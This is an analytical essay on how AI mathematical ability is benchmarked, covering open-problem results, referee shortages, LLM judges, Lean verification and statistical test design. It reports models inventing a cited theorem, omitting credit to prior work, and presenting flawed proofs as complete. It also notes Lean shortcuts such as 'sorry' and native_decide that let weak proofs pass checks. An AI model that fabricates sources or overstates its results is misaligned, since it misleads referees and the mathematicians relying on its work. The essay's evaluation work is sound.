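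The 68 conjectures of *FrontierMath Erdős* are a better test, because Bloom chose them for their difficulty before any model had solved them. Astra solved problem 1, among others, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers adds up to a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so do the first n powers of 2 for any n. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

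People and AI systems had solved a quarter of the conjectures by the end of October, about two months after Bloom finished choosing them.

The October manuscripts include larger results. One proves that Riemann's zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. Previous methods had excluded only a region whose width shrinks towards zero. Another lowers the exponent for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) from about 2.37 to 2.25, so the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than roughly n^2.25. Leech and colleagues say that the results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list by ProofAtlas, a website that tracks AI mathematics.

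If all 500 ranked problems were among the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, the model made progress on 90 of them (18%) and on about 8% of the rest. If only some were, its rate on the ranked problems was higher still. Either way, the model did not do worse on the more important problems, although OpenAI may have spent more on the famous ones, as it did on the zeta function. The ranking is also an imperfect measure of importance, since language models produce it by comparing pairs of problems and it does not represent a consensus of experts (ProofAtlas, *Top 500 Open Math Problems*, 2026).

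The full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz argues that it differs from earlier successes because people had named it for decades as the problem to watch. Until then it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The argument weakens the claim that models solve only easy problems, but the result doesn't show what a model can do alone, because Alpöge guided the work.

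A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. In July, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that inventing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Some of the October proofs also apply known techniques, though they show how much a known technique can achieve. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), invented a trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another part of mathematics. He found this trick, a favourite of his, and two papers that develop it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. Although the trick was his own, he called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

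Models no longer solve only problems that people have neglected, but on a list of serious open problems they still fail far more often than they succeed. About nine in ten of OpenAI's 4,000 problems saw no reported progress, and 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open at the end of October.

### Success rates by field

OpenAI's results range over algebra, geometry, probability and logic, according to Hindustan Times, so the model has considerable breadth. But the results don't show how its success rate varies between fields, because OpenAI has released no data on the failures. If the model solved 40 problems in combinatorics and 10 in topology, it might be four times as good at combinatorics, or OpenAI might have given it four times as many combinatorics problems.

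The other lists cover fields too unevenly to help much. Epoch AI says that its open problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory because problems in those fields call for objects that a program can check. The Erdős problems lean the same way because of Erdős's interests, and *FrontierMath Erdős* also reflects Bloom's. The ProofAtlas list of 500 problems is broader, with 117 in number theory and arithmetic geometry, 73 in geometry and topology, 57 in theoretical computer science and 34 in combinatorics and discrete geometry. A company that tried all 500 and published every outcome would produce a useful, if rough, comparison of the larger fields.

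### Is solving problems the right thing to count?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration against using open problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding.

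The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to almost always require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that produces solutions quickly, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, skips this process. If mathematicians then lose interest in the problem, the ideas in the solution may never spread. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed.

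If the signatories are right, a success rate on open problems measures something that has become less valuable. The rate was informative about human mathematicians because their solutions came with new ideas, but AI may solve problems without producing new ideas. The declaration contains no evidence of how often this happens, and Sauer's reaction suggests that at least some AI solutions contain ideas that specialists admire.

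*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested and on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and that a formally verified proof by a machine adds to their tools. He also thinks it would itself be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out not to be especially difficult for a machine. Nguyen works for a company that the declaration criticises. His point about existing practice is still correct, but it does not answer the worry that people will stop trying to understand.

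M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. He objects that universities and journals have for decades rewarded the number of papers, so it is strange to blame machines for producing them very efficiently. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for a change in how mathematicians judge one another. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways.

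Adamczewski and Bloom share part of the medallists' concern, although they built a benchmark of the kind the declaration opposes. Like First Proof's organisers, they acknowledge that their test leaves out the work of finding good questions. They also tried to understand what Astra had done. Its disproof of problem 1 builds a sequence of matrices with special properties. Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, because he found that more natural. He posted a detailed sketch on his website for other mathematicians to study.

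## Who can tell whether a specialist proof is correct?

Thomas Bloom could rework Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 because he knows that field well. Perhaps only a few dozen people in the world can tell whether a proof in a narrow specialty is correct, and a test in that specialty needs several of them.

For the June batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's authors to suggest referees, and it took several rounds of invitations to confirm three per problem. Even these specialists struggled with some of the proofs. One referee of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand it. The referees of its answer to Problem 8 spent a lot of time on one missing step, concluded that the missing claim was probably true, and still debated whether to reject the proof.

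The shortage of qualified referees limits how much anyone can test. If four systems each attempt 30 problems in one niche and two referees read each proof, the test needs 240 reports, or 20 from each of 12 willing specialists. The same few people may also have to write the problems and check the human solutions.

Proofs can arrive faster than people can check them, as OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts shows. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions in June, and at that rate OpenAI's manuscripts would need about 555. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that a sign error led to the withdrawals. A reader doesn't need rare expertise to understand a sign error, but does need to read the line that contains it.

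Grading a specialist proof takes the same knowledge as supervising the model that writes it. A run is still autonomous if a specialist only grades the finished proof, but if the model receives the verdict, the specialist is supervising it. A mathematician outside the field who gets a proof from a model needs a specialist to check it before using the result, however little help the model needed to write it.

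### Errors that an outsider would miss

GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, depended on a "Quoted Theorem" that the model attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper exists but contains no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially equivalent to the claim the model had to prove, so the rest of the argument was easy and correct. An outsider would see a short proof that relied on a published result by the person who set the problem.

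The same model's answer to Problem 5 contained a subtler error. The problem asks whether a randomly shaken string can have more than one long-run equilibrium. GPT-5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed that it holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 1/2, but the probability of this is zero.

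The difference is decisive here because only the false version rules out two equilibria. Suppose the string had two equilibria, each confined to its own set of shapes. Under the first, the shapes belonging to the second have total probability zero, so a statement can hold almost everywhere and still fail for all of them. The true result is therefore compatible with two equilibria. GPT-5.5 Pro had itself described this step as the key point. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

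Other answers in the June batch had faults that a reader could spot only by knowing the subject.

| Answer | What was wrong | What a reader had to know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Problem 3 | It used a lemma that the cited sources do not contain and that would imply a form of an unproved conjecture | That the conjecture is still open |
| ProofCouncil, Problem 8 | It presented the crucial claim as a known fact, with one citation that covers only a special case and another that is irrelevant | What the literature on the subject does and does not prove |
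| GPT-5.5 Pro, Problem 8 | It said that the crucial step followed by standard arguments, which are not sufficient | What the standard arguments can do |
| Momus, Problem 10 | It invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality | The real definition and its history |

A program that opens every cited paper could catch the invented theorem in Problem 4 and perhaps the wrong definition in Problem 10. It would have more trouble with ProofCouncil's Problem 8, where the claim may well be true but nobody has proved it.

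The referees' reports also give examples of the models' habit of explaining routine steps in detail and skipping the hard one. The UCLA harness's proof for Problem 9 included a justification that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 was clear through a long stretch of easy material, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books. This habit is particularly misleading for outsiders, because the easy steps are the ones they can check. If wrong proofs get those steps right as often as correct proofs do, checking them doesn't help an outsider judge whether the whole proof is correct.

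### Missing credit

Referees flagged missing or wrong citations in more than half of the 39 June solutions, including some with correct mathematics. ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 2 followed Richard Schwartz's published argument almost line by line in places. It reused his terminology and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. One referee, whose own work was the missing source, called this "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's paper immediately if a person had submitted it.

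First Proof did not fail correct proofs for bad citations, which is reasonable for a measure of correctness, but citations also help readers check a proof. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9 presented some results from recent papers as standard and did not indicate in the text which paper contained which result, so the referees found it harder to verify. Missing citations also make it harder to tell whether a model found an idea or adapted someone else's. An outsider who had not read Schwartz's paper might have thought the solution to Problem 2 was original.

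Models had improved by October, but their citations and exposition were still often poor. In First Proof's third batch, referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for exposition, although it solved nine of the ten problems. A badly written proof takes a specialist longer to check, even if it is correct.

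### Answer keys

A question with a checkable final answer needs specialists only once, to write and check the answer key. These keys contain many errors, because most have had few independent readers. Balakin and colleagues recount that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI then revised the collection and found errors in 42% of the problems, more than 18 months after the collection first appeared.

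The Leipzig questions went through a similar review. A language model flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, after which the contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and three were removed. During the later test runs, the contributors corrected four more answers. In three cases, GPT-5.5 Pro had already given the corrected answer, which the original key would have marked wrong.

Checking the questions where a strong model disagrees with the answer key is an easy way to find errors in the key, but it finds only some of them. The author and the model may make the same natural mistake, and nobody will notice because their answers agree. Reviewing only the disagreements can therefore raise a model's score but rarely lowers it. In the last stage of the Leipzig audit, for example, authors went back only to questions that every model had failed. A fairer audit would also recheck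 a random sample of the questions that models had apparently solved.

To check SOOHAK, their Korean collection of problems, Son and colleagues compared each contributor's answer with those of several models and corrected 87 submissions. An outside organisation then examined a random sample and flagged about 5% of it. Some flags came from the evaluator's misunderstandings, so Son and colleagues treat 5% as an upper limit on serious errors. They did not commission independent solutions for the whole collection, because a second person who could solve the hard problems was often too difficult to find.

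### Language models as judges

Language models already do much of the marking in these tests. For SOOHAK, GPT-5-Mini compared each final answer with the key, without seeing the question or the solution. This is much easier than judging a proof, because the model only has to decide whether two expressions are equal.

A system can reach the right conclusion by an argument that doesn't work, so checking its conclusion is not enough to check its proof. Jiang and colleagues tested a harness called Ansatz on the October problems of First Proof, and a second language model compared the results with the published answers. They describe these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so the grades aren't comparable to the referees' scores for the other systems.

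Some tests do ask a model to judge the proof. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) contains 398 challenges in theoretical computer science. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 read each proof, and the proof passes if at least two accept it. The paper reports inspecting ten accepted proofs and finding all ten correct. This is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26% among accepted proofs, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. Inspecting accepted proofs also can't show how many correct proofs the judges rejected.

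Judges do better with a correct proof to compare against. *TCSAlgBench* cites a related benchmark whose judge, given a reference proof, agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs. In a niche field, a reference proof exists only if a specialist has already solved the problem, and if a model finds a different proof, a specialist may still need to judge it.

Experts do not always agree with one another either. *GTBench* (2026) had three experts and GPT-4o grade proofs in graph theory, and measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two graders each pass half the proofs, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of them. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.68 on one set of proofs and 0.61 on another, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with a given expert. Their average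 kappa with GPT-4o on the first set was 0.50, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so this is weak evidence about current judges.

When several judges vote on a proof, the voting rule matters most if correct proofs are rare. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that unanimous votes make an acceptance more trustworthy, while majority votes accept more of the correct proofs. Suppose that ten of 100 proofs are correct, and that each of three judges independently accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. A majority vote would accept about 9.7 correct proofs and 9.4 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A unanimous vote would accept about 7.3 correct proofs and 0.7 wrong ones. Real judges, especially several runs of the same model, tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from voting would be smaller. The study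 also found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched leading models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. This makes screening many attempts affordable, but the best judge varied between samples and benchmarks.

A judge also needs a standard for how much a proof may leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives its judges two. The first, meant for olympiad solutions, treats a missing argument as a substantial fault if it isn't routine. The second, meant for expert-level proofs, treats even a difficult missing argument as a minor gap if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and the judge has found no reason why the route fails. The second standard is more lenient than First Proof's. A proof with one hard step missing could pass under it but fail under First Proof's, so a pass rate means little unless the reader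 knows which standard the judges applied.

Language models can also save specialists a good deal of time. In *ProofLoom* (2026), an expert and GPT-5.6 Sol independently rated formal proofs on a seven-point scale. When they agreed, the expert's rating stood, and a second expert concentrated on the cases where they disagreed. But if the first expert and the model make the same mistake, no one is likely to find it. Giving the second expert a few randomly chosen agreements as well would show how often that happens.

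### What a formal proof settles

A referee does not have to judge the argument in a formal proof, because Lean rejects any step with a sign error. Lean can still accept a proof when the sign error is in the theorem statement, so the referee has to check the statement.

Even the check of the argument depends on which shortcuts the tester allows. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which makes it accept a step without proof, and users can add axioms. Another command, native_decide, accepts the output of a compiled program instead of checking the calculation step by step. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports that excluding proofs that used this command removed 35 accepted proofs from nine runs of a rival system. Those proofs may be correct, but they relied on more software than the others did. A tester who knows none of the mathematics can run a screening tool that rejects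 all three shortcuts.

Checking the statement is harder to automate. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, because it requires division to give some result for every pair of numbers. A mathematician who conjectures that 1/x is never zero assumes that x isn't zero. If the Lean version omits that condition, a model can disprove it by setting x = 0, and Lean will accept the disproof.

Similar mismatches occur in the public libraries of formal conjectures that tests use. *h1* proved eight statements from one such library, but two of them, both about graphs (networks of points and links), had to be corrected first. The Lean version of one measured the original graph instead of its complement, which links exactly the pairs of points that the original leaves unlinked. The other used the wrong quantity. If the model had proved the uncorrected versions, Lean would have accepted the proofs, but the original conjectures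 would still have been open.

This check still takes specialists much less work than refereeing does. To trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician has to understand five theorems and the definitions behind them and can leave the other 17 million lines to the computer. The check reduces specialists' work least in a niche whose central objects are missing from Mathlib. Somebody then has to define those objects before stating the theorem, and a specialist who also reads Lean has to check each definition, because one that is slightly too narrow can make a hard theorem trivial. There may be very few such specialists.

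### The Grothendieck case

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) examined what else a formal proof can leave undone. They asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to formalise a theorem of Alexander Grothendieck about cohomology. Cohomology assigns to a space a sequence of groups, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, that measure obstacles to combining local information into global information. Under the theorem, for a large class of spaces important in algebraic geometry, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero.

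Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by defining its terms conveniently. They also gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, it had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines that Lean accepted.

One of the two authors, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code. The proof had the expected structure, but the reviewer considered only one of the agent's 62 new definitions well made. One definition only renamed the statement that a number is less than the dimension of the space, which got in the way of Lean's automatic simplification. Another defined finitely generated subsheaves, a general notion, only in the special case that this proof needed. Someone who later needs the general notion might find it easier to start again.

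The agent spent about two more weeks revising the code with this review as its checklist. It handled specific requests well, such as removing an unnecessary condition from a group of lemmas. But its definitions did not noticeably improve, and it could rarely find similar problems that the reviewer had not pointed out. The evidence comes from one project and one reviewer, who was also an author and knew which version was which. Newer agents may do better.

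None of these faults casts doubt on the theorem, because its statement used none of the agent's definitions. They do make the result less useful to mathematicians who want to build on it, and they suggest caution about letting a model define the objects in its own theorem. The reviewer mainly complained that the definitions were hard to reuse, not that they were wrong, but a specialist would still have to read every definition the statement depends on.

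### Knowing when not to answer

Each wrong proof takes up specialists' time, so a system that recognises its own failures is easier to test and more useful. On Problem 5 in June, UCLA's harness and Momus both flagged gaps in their proofs, while GPT-5.5 Pro presented its flawed argument as a complete proof. All three received the verdict "reject", but a mathematician would much rather have one of the first two answers, because finding the flaw in the third took an expert.

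Under First Proof's October scoring, wrong proofs could lose points, unlike openly partial answers. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system that submits ten proofs and gets four right finishes with −2. Anthropic's Siege, which submitted five and got three right, would finish with 1 despite solving fewer problems. With two or three referees per proof, Siege's five blanks also saved specialists 10 to 15 reports.

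Prompts that discourage giving up can bring out more of a model's ability, but they may also encourage it to present an unfinished argument as finished. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro in June told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. With only one run per problem, we can't tell whether the prompt had this effect. First Proof could test this by running the same model on the same problems with a prompt that allows partial answers, and comparing how often it falsely claims success.

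Specialists sometimes write flawed questions, and SOOHAK tests whether models notice the flaws. It includes 99 questions that its reviewers had rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model scored only if it identified the flaw. A definite answer counted as a failure, as did a refusal without a mathematical reason.

| Model | Flaw identified, average of three attempts | Flaw identified at least once in three attempts |
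|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3% | 5% |

No model averaged above 50%. The rates of at least one success are higher, but they are of little use to someone who gets two confident answers and one objection and can't tell which to believe. Newer models may do better.

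More computing helped GPT-OSS-120B solve hard problems but did not help it catch flawed questions. At the higher settings, the share of flawed questions it caught at least once fell from 61% to 56%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A model that called every question flawed would get full marks on these 99, so the score has to be read alongside results on sound questions. Son and colleagues averaged each model's scores on their easier problems, their hard problems and the flawed ones. On the two sets of sound problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 62.4% to 61.2%. With the flawed questions included, GPT-5 led by 61.3% to 58.4%.

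## How should a model be tested in a single narrow field?

Broad tests such as the Leipzig collection, SOOHAK and First Proof may have only one problem in a given specialty, so specialists learn almost nothing from them about how far a model can go in their own field. To learn this, they would have to write their own test. Six to ten specialists could do so if they made most of the decisions before seeing any results.

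### Writing problems at several levels

The testers first have to write down what the field includes, for example by listing a few survey papers and the questions they cover. Otherwise someone can dismiss a failure by saying the problem belonged to another field. Several people should write the problems, because one author's problems may all depend on the same few tricks.

The problems also need to range from easy to very hard. Difficulty can be measured by how long a specialist who has never seen the problem would need to solve it, such as an hour, a day, a week or a month. Ten problems at each level make 40. The group can invent the hour-long problems, but the month-long ones will have to come from finished but unpublished research. Contributors told Son and colleagues that writing a single question for SOOHAK's hardest set often took a day or more.

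Authors can misjudge how long their own problems take to solve. Problem 1 in First Proof's June batch took its two authors several days, but Abouzaid and colleagues report that a referee thought an expert who knew certain earlier papers well could solve it in a few hours. At least two other specialists should therefore estimate how long each problem takes. They can time themselves solving the short ones.

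Even accurate times may not match how hard problems are for a model, as happened in First Proof's June batch. Those problems came from different fields, so the mismatch may be smaller within a single field, but it is still a good reason to have several problems at each level.

### Running and grading the test

Before the first run, the group should publish a dated plan that fixes the model, prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts and definition of a solved problem. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions with final answers. It scored 52% without tools, 60% with web search, and 50% with web search and a code interpreter. A group that chose the tools after seeing these scores could move the result by ten points.

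If the model attempts each of the 40 problems ten times, in a new conversation each time, it will produce 400 proofs. With two referees per proof, that requires 800 reports, more than any small field can supply. *IMProofBench*, a private collection of 77 research-level problems by 44 mathematicians, suggests a way to need fewer reports by including 129 sub-questions that software can mark. The model submits its proof before it receives the sub-questions, so they cannot act as hints.

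One problem asks for a formula for the number of stable graphs (networks used in algebraic geometry) with three edges and genus g. Its sub-questions ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model gave the kind of formula requested and received full marks. Another gave a formula that required adding up g terms and received two marks out of three. A program could use either formula to answer the sub-questions, so only a person reading the solutions would notice the difference.

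The problem's author marks each proof from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. In a small check where several people marked the same answers, they agreed on about 90% of the overall marks. On the 45 problems with both sub-question scores and proof marks, the correlation between the two was 0.51, so sub-questions are a useful but rough guide. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, scored 75% on the sub-questions and wrote complete proofs for 49% of the 77 problems.

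Software could mark the sub-questions for all 400 attempts while referees graded one proof per problem, which would take 80 referee reports. The group should pick that proof at random, because picking the most promising one would add a specialist's judgement to the model's score. The graded sample can then correct the automatic scores. For example, if the model answers the sub-questions correctly in half of the attempts, and referees accept 60% of the sampled proofs from those attempts and 4% of the others, the estimated solve rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 4% = 32%.

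### Finding the depth

Plotting the solve rate at each level gives a curve. In the invented results below, one group tested a model in its niche, and a second group used the same protocol in a well-studied field.

| Specialist's time | Working hours | Niche (invented) | Well-studied field (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| One day | 8 | 70% | 90% |
| One week | 40 | 30% | 65% |
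| One month | 160 | 5% | 35% |

Plots of such results usually put time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. In the niche, the curve falls to one half midway between a working day and a working week, at √(8 × 40) ≈ 18 hours. In the other field, it reaches one half midway between a working week and a working month, at √(40 × 160) = 80 hours. The model's depth is therefore about two working days in the niche and two working weeks in the other field.

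Joining the points uses only the two levels on either side of the crossing. A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for success rates, uses all four levels and gives 15 hours for the less-studied field and 83 for the well-studied one. With ten problems per level, the 95% confidence intervals are about 7 to 34 hours and 27 to 250 hours, respectively. The estimate for the well-studied field is about 5.5 times as high, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 22.

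The halfway point is better for comparing fields, because results near the middle of a curve locate it more precisely than results near the ends. Someone who needs a dependable assistant may care more about where the curve falls to 80%, which is about 3 hours in the niche and 15 in the other field.

The comparison also depends on a week of work meaning the same in both fields. If the niche's specialists optimistically rate two-week problems as one-week problems, the model will look weaker there than it is. A few people who know both fields could check this by estimating times for a sample of problems from each.

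### Separating breadth from depth

A statistical model can describe many fields at once. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The model is:

log-odds of success = general ability + field term − problem difficulty

The field term is a language model's advantage or disadvantage in a particular field. A model with a general ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 1 in a field where its field term is 0, and a 27% chance where its field term is −1. The halfway point on the depth curve is where difficulty equals general ability plus the field term.

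The spread of the field terms measures how uneven the model's ability is across fields. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time in a typical field. If the standard deviation of the field terms is 0.2, it has a 45% chance of solving that problem in a field one standard deviation below average. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance is 27%. A broad model has high general ability and a small spread. If the spread is large, a model with the same general ability is much stronger in some fields than in others, and its average is a poor guide to its ability in any one of them.

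Schmitt and colleagues fit a related statistical model to their marks. It gives every language model an ability and every problem a difficulty, with further terms for the steps between marks of 0, 1, 2 and 3. They use it to estimate missing marks, since specialists cannot grade every new system on every old problem. The statistical model has no term for a problem's field, and 77 problems spread over many fields would be too few to estimate one for each.

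Field terms are also hard to estimate because, if every language model does badly on a niche's problems, the scores alone cannot show whether the problems are difficult or the models are weak in that field. The elliptic curve theorems in AutoformBench, for example, were hard for all nine models, and either explanation is possible. How long specialists take on the same problems can settle the question, because it measures difficulty without using any model's score. Without those times, a field term shows only whether one model is weaker in the niche than the others.

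The statistical model is most useful when a niche has few problems. Suppose a language model solves three of ten problems in a niche, and 60% of equally difficult problems across many other fields. Its success rate in the niche is 30%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 60%. But if its success rates are similar in most fields, a true rate 30 points below average would be surprising. The best estimate is therefore a weighted average of the niche result and the general one, calculated on the log-odds scale, which statisticians call borrowing strength.

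The weight on the niche's own result is σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is the standard deviation of the field terms and s, about 0.69 here, is the standard error of the niche's log-odds. If σ is 0.5, the weight is 34%, and the estimate for the niche rises from 30% to 49%, with an interval of about 31% to 68%. If σ is 1, the weight is 68% and the estimate is 39%.

Adjusting a niche's score toward the average of other fields reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide a real weakness. The calculation treats the niche as an ordinary member of the group. If specialists chose it because its literature is tiny and much of its knowledge is unwritten, the average of better-documented fields is a poor guide. They should report the raw score next to the adjusted one. They also need results from perhaps a dozen fields to estimate σ, the spread between fields.

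### How many problems are enough?

Suppose a model would solve 50% of the problems in one field and 70% in another, and researchers want to detect the difference. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of problems needed in each field is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

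Distinguishing a 50% success rate in one field from a 70% rate in another takes about 90 problems per field (7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04), assuming a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385, and 30% from 70% only 21. With ten problems per field, a test would detect a difference between 50% and 70% only about 15% of the time. Most niches could not produce 90 unpublished problems, so a narrow test can realistically detect only large differences.

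Running a model many times on each problem measures its solve rate less precisely than spending the same number of attempts on different problems. When Balakin and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 20 times on each Leipzig question, it always succeeded or always failed on 52 of them. Of the other 48, it solved 12 in one to four attempts, nine in five to nine, seven in ten to 14, and 20 in 15 to 19. Based on these figures, about 70% of the variation in its results comes from differences between questions and about 30% from luck on individual attempts, which is the only part that repetition reduces. If a narrow field's problems behaved like the Leipzig questions, 20 attempts at each of ten problems would measure GPT-5.5's solve rate about as precisely as one attempt at each of 14. For Claude Opus 4.7, whose results were more erratic, the equivalent would be one attempt at each of about 20.

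Repeated attempts are still worth making because a single attempt cannot show whether the model always fails a problem or only usually does. But repeating the attempts does not show how the model would do on problems the group did not write.

Testing two models on the same problems can give a clearer comparison than testing them on separate sets of the same size. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 of 100 Leipzig questions and Claude Opus 5 solved 75 of the same 100. Opus 5.5 solved 12 that Opus 5 missed, and Opus 5 solved two that Opus 5.5 missed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. If the scores had come from two separate sets of 100 questions, a gap at least as large would occur between equally good models about 8% of the time.

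The same method can compare one model with and without a hint, or with and without a harness. It can't compare two fields, because each field has its own problems. Testing whether a model is weaker in a niche than elsewhere therefore requires the large samples, or a difference as large as the one in the invented example. Even in that example, with 40 problems per field and a fivefold difference in depth, a repeat of the test would find a significant difference only about two times in three.

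### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Benchmark writers often try a question on current models and keep it only if the models fail. This prevents the test from becoming too easy, but it changes what the score means.

| Test | Rule for keeping a question |
|---|---|
| Leipzig | At most three of five models answered it correctly |
| SOOHAK, hardest set | A panel of large open-weight models all failed it; another 112 of the 340 questions came from a separate purchase without this rule |
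| First Proof, June | Writers excluded problems that a standard method or a nearby published proof would solve, after trying them on four models |
| *IMProofBench* | The model's performance played no part in acceptance |

Suppose a group writes 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. If the group keeps only the questions that the model fails in one attempt, about five easy and 45 hard ones remain. On a second attempt, the model would solve about 4.5 of each, or 9 of the 50 (18%). Another model with the same average ability but entirely different strengths would still solve about 50% and rank far ahead.

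On SOOHAK's hardest set, Gemini 3 Pro was right in 30% of its attempts, while no open-weight model exceeded 14%. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that open-weight models cope less well with unpublished mathematics. But the questions were filtered based on the failures of a panel of open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, so the filter may account for some of the gap. It probably does not explain all of it, since Kimi 2.5 and GLM-5 also scored low, and the paper does not name them as panel members.

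The maker of the Lean AI formalization leaderboard acknowledges the same problem. Harmonic's Aristotle helped prepare many of the leaderboard's problems, and the maker usually dropped any that Aristotle could solve in a single query, so it "has a handicap on the leaderboard".

In a test of depth, a filter does more damage because it removes the easy end of the curve. The hour-long problems that remain are unusually hard for the model, so its solve rate may look almost as low at one hour as at one week. A filter can also hide the difference between fields. If a model solves 80% of the problems in a well-studied field and 20% in a niche, authors who want 20 failures from each must write about 100 problems in the first and 25 in the second. The finished test has 20 failures from each field, and the evidence that the model is weaker in the niche is discarded with the solved problems.

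Specialists who want to measure depth should therefore keep every sound problem, including those that the model solves at once. If they do filter, they should publish how many questions they rejected at each level. *IMProofBench*'s rule is right but not a complete safeguard, because its contributors can test drafts on GPT-5.5 and may still make a question harder after seeing the model solve it. Leipzig contributors often revised questions in response to the models' replies, even when the questions had already passed the filter.

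### Two attempts to measure depth

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) measures how long a model can keep answering correctly as questions on a subject become more specialised. Its program starts with basic questions. When the model answers correctly, the program picks a concept from the answer, looks up a fact about it and asks about that fact. A model that mentions influenza viruses might next have to name the mutations that make them resistant to a drug. Early questions draw on Wikipedia, and later ones draw on professional literature.

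The program gives the model 30 questions at each depth and multiplies the share answered correctly by the shares from all earlier depths. If a model gets 80%, 50% and 50% right at the first three depths, the products are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Their sum, 1.4, is its "expected valid depth". The program stops when the product falls below 0.2.

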